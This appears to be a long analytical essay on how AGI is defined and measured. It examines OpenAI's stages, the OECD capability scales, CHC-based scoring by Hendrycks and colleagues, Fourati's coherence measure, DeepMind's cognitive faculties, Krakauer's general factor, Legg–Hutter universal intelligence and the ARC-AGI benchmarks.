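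AI progress has matched the order of the stages poorly. In 2026 AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics, while agents still failed many ordinary office tasks. The fourth stage seems to have arrived before the third was complete. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures, but no program can reliably check whether a reply to an annoyed customer was tactful.

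How badly the order fails depends on which definition of "innovator" one uses. If an innovator only has to "aid in invention", AlphaFold arguably qualified before ChatGPT existed, which would put the fourth stage before the first. If it has to develop innovations by itself, the mathematical results are a better test. OpenAI could reply that the stages describe what its general systems do reliably, and that success in mathematics alone isn't enough. That is reasonable, but it requires setting a minimum number of fields in which a system must innovate.

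### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, replace the single ladder with nine scales of five levels each. The OECD wanted policymakers to be able to compare AI with human abilities without having to interpret benchmarks. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 experts, including computer scientists and psychologists, helped to develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that formal tests that both people and machines could take would be ideal, but many areas have none. The experts used whatever tests, competitions and studies of individual systems they could find, and relied on their own judgement for the rest.

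The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Leading systems | Examples of what they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Sound reasoning, freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO | A body (GPT-4o), advanced problem solving (AIBO) |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs | Handling everyday descriptions of problems |
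| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games | Intentions, assessment of its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Working in clutter |
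| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots | Reliable multi-step tasks |

No single system had this profile. The creativity rating came from AlphaZero and the problem-solving rating from planning programs, while language models were typically at Level 2 for creativity and closer to Level 1 for problem solving. Combining ratings from different systems is a sensible way to describe AI as a whole, but it becomes a problem when the OECD suggests Level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Nine specialised machines could together meet that benchmark without any of them being general. The benchmark also requires manual dexterity, which Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition.

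The ratings cluster at 2 and 3 partly because the OECD built the scales with steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and unsolved ones at the upper levels. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60 percent of the way to human ability, or that the remaining steps will take as long as the earlier ones.

The rule for assigning a level isn't consistent either. A system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at a level according to the overview, but "all aspects" according to the chapter on methods. The choice matters for language, where the experts put the best models on the border between Levels 2 and 3. They settled on 3 despite the models' poor reasoning, invented facts and inability to keep learning, but the stricter rule would have led to a 2.

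The OECD acknowledges some other inconsistencies. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The scales also differ on the level at which AI should overcome its tendency to invent facts. The knowledge scale puts this at Level 5, but the metacognition scale requires a system to evaluate knowledge critically at Level 3. The same improvement could therefore count as a moderate step on one scale and the final step on another.

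These ratings are two years old. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD team promised an update in early 2026 that would cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. In June 2026, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI but no new ratings.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares AI's abilities on the nine scales with what each occupation requires and calculates an "AI Capability Gap". A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

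Combining the scales brings back the problem that separate scales were meant to avoid. A job that requires little of most abilities can have a small total gap, yet a machine may be unable to do it because it lacks one ability. A robot that can't work in clutter will struggle in a busy kitchen even if it meets every other requirement. The OECD rightly stresses that the measure does not predict automation or job losses.

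### Faults the ladders share

Several scales are still better than one for showing uneven ability. A system that is good at language and bad at handling objects gets two different ratings, and nobody has to decide which ability should come first. But each of the OECD's scales is a ladder that combines several abilities, and language models skipped a level on the problem-solving scale. They could accept problems stated in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but were nearer Level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve.

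When systems can skip levels, "reaching Level 4" has two possible meanings. Suppose a system meets the standards for OpenAI's first, second and fourth stages but not the third. It is at the fourth stage if only the highest stage passed counts, but at the second if it must also have passed every stage below. OpenAI's list doesn't specify which reading applies. Reporting a separate result for each stage would avoid the problem, but would not give a single overall level.

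Ladders can also mix up what a system can do with what people allow it to do. A carmaker could sell a system capable of driving unsupervised as Level 2 by requiring the driver to watch the road. An AI agent can't act on its own for several days if its user insists on approving every email. The driving levels are supposed to describe such arrangements, so the mistake is to read them as measures of ability. OpenAI's list is harder to defend because its second stage concerns only skill, while its third depends partly on permission. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating autonomy separately from ability.

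Wide levels can hide large improvements. The OECD's problem-solving levels depend heavily on how someone presents a problem. Level 2 includes mathematical problems stated in the field's usual terms, which covers both textbook exercises and many famous conjectures. A system could progress from solving those exercises to solving those conjectures and still be rated Level 2 if it remained poor at the social and everyday reasoning required for Level 3. More levels would help but would also create more boundaries to argue about. Publishing the underlying test results with each rating would show progress within a level.

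The top levels are the hardest to observe. The OECD criticises DeepMind's Superhuman level as abstract and difficult to measure. Yet the OECD's own highest level for social interaction calls for "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which no finite test could confirm. SAE International avoids this problem by letting the manufacturer assign Level 5, but that makes the level a statement about the design instead of a test result. A more useful top level would specify something testers could observe, such as recognising 500 acquaintances and remembering what each of them said a year ago.

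## Can tests of human cognition define AGI?

For the OECD's scales, experts wrote their own descriptions of each ability. Two other groups start from psychology, where researchers have tested people's minds for more than a century. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues score systems out of 100, with 100 meaning AGI. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a system with a sample of adults on ten abilities and reporting each result separately.

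### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together.

Suppose a thousand people take three tests about words and three about shapes. People who do well on one word test usually do well on the other two, and the shape tests show the same pattern. Word scores also correlate with shape scores, but less strongly. A researcher using factor analysis might explain these correlations with a word factor, a shape factor and a more general factor behind both.

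To apply the method, researchers look for the factors whose predicted correlations between tests best match all the observed ones. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. If vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the word factor, reading scores have a correlation of 0.7 with it, and nothing else links the two tests, their correlation with each other should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers then name each factor after the tests that depend on it most.

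In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated, and proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. David Krakauer recounts the later history in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. One general component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, which leaves much for more specific abilities to explain.

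CHC theory therefore has three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern or remembering which items belong together. Nearly all major intelligence tests for people now follow this structure.

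Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Critics reply that each test may draw on many small processes, and that scores would be correlated if the tests shared some of them, even without a single general ability. On that view, *g* summarises a person's scores, as a stock-market index summarises share prices, but doesn't cause them.

### A score out of 100

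Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and leave out physical skills. The table shows their 2025 results, with each ability rescaled to a score out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
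| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
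| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Anyone who predicts when AI will reach 100 by extending the trend in the total score is assuming that these three abilities will soon start improving.

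Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights within each ability matter too. Planning is worth one point of the 100, the same as moving a pointer quickly, which a tester can check by asking for as many circles as possible in 20 seconds with a mouse. Few people would consider these equally important to general intelligence.

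The standard is also stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastering every area on the list, which many people with degrees have not done. Calculus is worth two points, so a historian who never learned it could score at most 98, short of the threshold for AGI. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing schemes, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

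*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed test. Testers can use the best questions available and reword them in case a developer trained its model on the originals. This protects the definition from saturation and contamination. But graders have to decide whether a system has really mastered a task, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different scores, so the definition is less operational than it seems from its single score.

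The definition's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and much stronger models have appeared since. In September 2026 the AGI Society found that GPT-6 Astra had not yet been tested directly on several proposed components of general intelligence.

### What to do with a zero

GPT-5's ten scores have a mean of 57, a median of 50 and a minimum of 0. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is also 0 because one of the scores is 0. The mean measures how much of the list GPT-5 has mastered, but someone who thinks a mind without lasting memory cannot be general would use the minimum or the geometric mean.

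Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the second view. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, and warn that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. But if a mind is limited by its worst parts, an average is a strange way to combine the scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an alternative that penalises uneven scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is:

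*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

An exponent *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents give weak scores more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18.

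Fourati averages the results over every exponent from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. The calculations use a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of the ten scores above.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score (average over the whole range) | 7 | 24 |

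GPT-5's score falls so far almost entirely because of its zero for storing memories. When one of ten scores is zero and *p* is positive, the generalised mean of all ten equals the generalised mean of the other nine multiplied by 0.9^(1/*p*). This factor is 0.9 when *p* is 1, 0.81 when *p* is 0.5, and only about 0.35 when *p* is 0.1. Negative exponents would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. The generalised mean is then close to zero over most of the negative half of *p*'s range, which roughly halves the final average.

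The tiny number that replaces a zero score has a large effect. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati's table gives 16, which fits a replacement value of one millionth of full marks. A replacement value of one percent would have given about 39. Small improvements in ability can also change the results a lot. No tester could reliably tell a 0 from a 1 out of 100 on an ability as broad as storing memories. Yet if GPT-5's score for it rose from 0 to 1, its ordinary average would rise by 0.1, while its coherence score would jump from about 23 to about 36 (using the ten scores in the first table).

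Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on them. This is weak evidence, since a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions. Scores can also change quickly, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent on the same puzzles, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

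The coherence measure addresses a fault in the ordinary average, but a simpler rule would too. A definition could require a minimum score on every ability, such as 50, as well as a high average. GPT-5 would have failed this minimum on five of the ten abilities, and readers could see which ones.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but draw on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence tests. Eight of them are building blocks:

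- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which includes judging how reliable one's own knowledge is
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. Mathematics and speed, which are separate abilities in the Hendrycks definition, are not faculties here. Learning and memory are separate because a system can fail at either one. For example, a system that takes in a correction but has lost it a week later has failed at memory, whereas failing to take it in at all is a failure of learning.

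The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions they have kept private. The tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people, so that a system can't do well just because it handles one kind of question well. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

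The result is a cognitive profile with ten separate scores. Burnell and colleagues want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. They set no pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system above the human median on all ten is likely to perform well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

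They do say that falling behind people on even one faculty would show that a system lacked the generality of human intelligence. If "behind" means below the median, most people would fail too, since few are above the median at everything. The rule makes more sense if it compares a system with humanity's whole range of abilities rather than with any one person.

### Building the tests

In March 2026 there weren't enough good tests to carry out this plan. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, that offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of the five abilities where good ones were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the contest was held because existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes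 it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a winner in the executive functions category, which consists of simple games whose conditions change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. This is a recognisable failure of flexibility that a single test score for reasoning could easily hide.

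Turn Bench also shows that the contest fell far short of what Burnell and colleagues had asked for. Only five people tried the harder set of games. They found it easy, but five testers can't represent the adult population. The designers admit they did not show that scores stay stable when the prompts change, or that doing well in the games predicts doing well at real work.

Four entries won grand prizes of $25,000. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* identifies one as GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry, but offers no other evidence. Even if AI did write the entry, it could still be a good test, and checking it against a large group of people would be a better way to find out than guessing who wrote it.

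Neither the framework paper nor the contest announcement includes results from a representative human sample, and the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced DeepMind's next public benchmark, the 544-prompt Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November. The exam checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). It could reveal a lot about jaggedness, but it does not supply the percentiles that a cognitive profile needs.

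### Are these the parts of a machine's mind?

The main objection to both schemes is that the abilities that distinguish one person from another are not necessarily the parts of a machine's mind. Factor analysis finds abilities by studying differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, almost everyone can remember what they had for breakfast. Nearly everyone would get full marks on a test of this, so the scores wouldn't correlate with anything, even though a machine might fail the test completely.

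A machine can also have one ability without others that usually accompany it in people. Most people read with their eyes, but GPT-4 received text directly, so it scored 60 for reading and writing and 0 for vision. Repeating a long string of digits backwards is a sign of good working memory in a person, and people who can do it also tend to be good at other mental tasks. But a very simple program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else, so testers can't assume that a machine that passes the test has the other abilities they would expect in a person.

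Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that testing narrow abilities one at a time makes it harder for a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. They acknowledge that the ten abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, requires vision, hearing and working memory together.

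Burnell and colleagues make a more modest claim, describing what a system should be able to do and leaving open how it does it. They call their list a starting point, and expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines and that machines will have others that people lack. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes language models as intelligent but calls it odd to credit them with cognitive abilities, and suggests that machines may need new terms.

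These defences are good enough for a checklist. A driving examiner can mark mirrors, signalling and parking separately without believing that each has its own place in the driver's brain. Similarly, if people can remember yesterday's conversation and a system can't, the system has failed to match people, whatever the structure of its mind. The objection is more serious for a total score. CHC theory gives no reason to divide a machine's abilities into ten equal parts, so GPT-5's score of 57 depends as much on that division as on what GPT-5 can do.

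It also does not establish what the scores predict. Psychologists have decades of evidence that *g* predicts people's performance at work, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects what an AI system can do in practice.

### A general factor in AI

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to machines by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing because researchers had not run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones.

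Eight of the benchmarks had enough overlapping scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive and averaged 0.82. Krakauer then took the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks and found the single weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This general factor, which he calls *G*, explained 90 percent of the variation, far more than the 40 to 60 percent typical for people. An earlier study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, by Ilić and Gignac, found about 66 percent.

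Part of the explanation is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Release dates alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, *G* still explained 77 percent of the variation.

He also found signs that *G* was weakening. Across four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the fall to models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that AI is developing many kinds of ability instead of one general one.

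The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The last group contains only four models, and Krakauer accepts that they can't confirm a second factor. Saturation may also have contributed, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, the small differences between them are a poor guide to their abilities.

Another of his results is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. After removing *G*, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative and the average was −0.24, which he took as a sign that *G* had masked specialisation. But all five benchmarks had almost the same weight in *G*, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this produces an average correlation of about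 −0.25 even if no model specialises.

The correlations between particular benchmarks are more informative. After he removed *G*, scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on advanced science questions, and scores on simple word problems still correlated with scores on short programming tasks. This hints at two groups of skills, though neither corresponds neatly to one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*.

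Even a strong general factor would not show that any model was generally intelligent. The factor reflects how well a score on one test predicts scores on others, but a definition of AGI has to specify how high the scores must be. If three models scored 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on every test, a single factor would explain all the differences between them, even though all three had very low scores. The factor also does not reflect weaknesses that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing memories, so that ability contributed nothing to the difference between them.

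### Do search and long context count as memory?

A model's context is the text it can take in at once, such as a long conversation or all the code for a program. Models lack lasting memory, so developers often use a long context to show them their earlier work each time. Developers also let models search documents or the internet for facts the models might otherwise get wrong.

*A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions". Hendrycks and colleagues object that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They say search hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no growing store of its own experiences. They suggest that a true memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it learns.

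Burnell and colleagues are more permissive. They regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain that machines need not copy. They would test how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so. This fits their preference for testing a system together with its built-in tools.

The disagreement affects the score. One task in the Hendrycks definition is to remind a user what is on a shopping list. An assistant that saved the list in a file and reopened it the next day would succeed, and a grader would have to decide whether that was memory or a contortion. If such notes had earned GPT-5 half marks for storing memories, its average would have risen from 57 to 62 and its coherence score from about 23 to about 57.

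It seems unfair to forbid machines to use notebooks when people use them, but a notebook replaces only some of what memory does. An accountant who could no longer form new memories could look up a client's address but might have to relearn the firm's new software every morning. Written instructions would help, though they are a poor substitute for practice. Similarly, a system might keep excellent notes on every correction a user had made and still not get better at the work.

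The gap remained in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems learned only during training or from their context. The adapter that later raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 carried the model's reasoning from one request to the next, but only within a single task, which is much easier than remembering a colleague's preferences for a month.

A fair test would allow notes and search, but they would not be enough to pass. Testers could work with a system for several weeks, produce more material than it can reread, and then ask about details that nobody had marked as important. They could also repeat one kind of task throughout to see whether the system improved with practice. People in the comparison group would get the same notebooks and search engine.

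## Can AGI be defined by the ability to learn?

DeepMind's cognitive framework lists learning as one of ten faculties, but other researchers consider it the essence of general intelligence. They care less about what a system already knows than about how well it handles tasks that nobody prepared it for.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest definition of this kind, describing intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well it is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. An intelligent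 player would also keep track of the results and change strategy if the coins turned out to be biased.

Their formula gives an agent π its Legg–Hutter score, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which Legg and Hutter limit to at most 1.
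- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The score rewards learning because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

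Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and no procedure can always identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce estimates that eventually approach the true value, but it can't determine how close they are.

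The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the shortest programs. Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. On one machine, the shortest program for A takes 3 bits and the one for B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B scores 0.1125, and an agent that earns 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B scores 0.075. On a machine where A takes 5 bits and B takes 3, the scores swap and the second agent ranks higher.

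Either machine is a valid choice. Program lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one machine's language into the other's. But a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and decision making but rejects this appeal. That is reasonable, because a rule for choosing between hypotheses doesn't determine which environments matter. Noughts and crosses is far simpler than a hospital ward, but few people would give it more weight in a test of intelligence. The formula defines complete generality precisely, but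 it is a poor basis for publicly judging whether a system is AGI.

### Skill that money can buy

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent whose designers had built in the rules of a million games would collect more reward in those games, just as if it had learned them.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this difference is crucial. Given unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, a system can reach any level of skill at a task, however badly it learns. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess and do so using abilities that also work elsewhere. A chess program may have no such abilities, and Chollet attributes the intelligence behind it to the researchers who wrote it.

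Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison must specify the range of tasks and account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from anything it had practised. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. If the first had already practised a thousand similar games, its faster learning is much weaker evidence of greater intelligence.

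*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. An elderly judge, for example, may be slow to learn new software and still reason superbly about law. Legg and Hutter considered a similar question, whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They answered that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence is the ability to adapt quickly.

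Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which turned his definition of intelligence into a definition of AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation's test of this ability is now in its third version.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with Chollet's 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid is black with winding green lines. In the second grid, every black area that the green lines enclose has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their border are still black. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

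The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as "inside" and "outside". Each has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help, and each provides far too few examples for ordinary statistical training. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next four years but made little progress on the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent in a run that used far more computing power. Unlike earlier models, it worked through long chains of reasoning before answering. The foundation says its puzzles detected this new ability. The claim is reasonable because as late as March 2026 the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1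 without such reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its puzzles required combining several rules, and people needed about five minutes for each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. The winning program in that year's contest, which limits how much computing power entrants can use, solved 24.03 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25 percent and that three other teams also passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that this was the first time anyone had won the grand prize.

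*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Several copies of an open language model write programs to transform the grids, then test those programs on the examples, and a further step inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

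### Did the models learn or practise?

By Chollet's definition, these scores may overstate a model's intelligence, since a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles may not need to learn much from a new one. The foundation suspects that models have had this kind of practice. Its review of that year's results (ARC Prize, 2025) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the puzzles' colours by name, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training.

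Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't solve this problem. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation could not tell whether anyone had done this deliberately or how much it had helped. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also describes a specialised solver from the company Poetiq, which has a model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, at nearly 40 times the cost per puzzle.

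Results differ when researchers restrict the training data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and Vakde considers that benchmark still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

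These projects fit Chollet's definition better than the headline scores do, because outsiders can see what the systems started with. Few people outside the big AI companies know what a leading model was trained on, so its score measures its skill at unfamiliar puzzles but not how efficiently it acquired that skill.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, measures part of this efficiency directly. It consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. In one game, cd82, the player gets no instructions and has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, then use both to reproduce a target pattern.

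The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level compared with people who were also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the players who completed it, *h*, and compares it with the system's number, *a*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the median player needs 10 actions to finish a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent for that level and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. A system can score slightly more than 100 percent for a level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The total score is the average over all games.

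Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes slow learning. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25 percent for the game, while one that matches people on the first three levels and never finishes the other two scores 40 percent.

The measure counts only actions in the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so the measure reflects how much experience a system needs but not how much computing it uses.

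The human standard is easy to misread too. The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Players who gave up on a level don't affect its median. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on a set of 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 discovered both keys in the game cd82 within six steps but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, became more confident in it, and got stuck on the second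 level.

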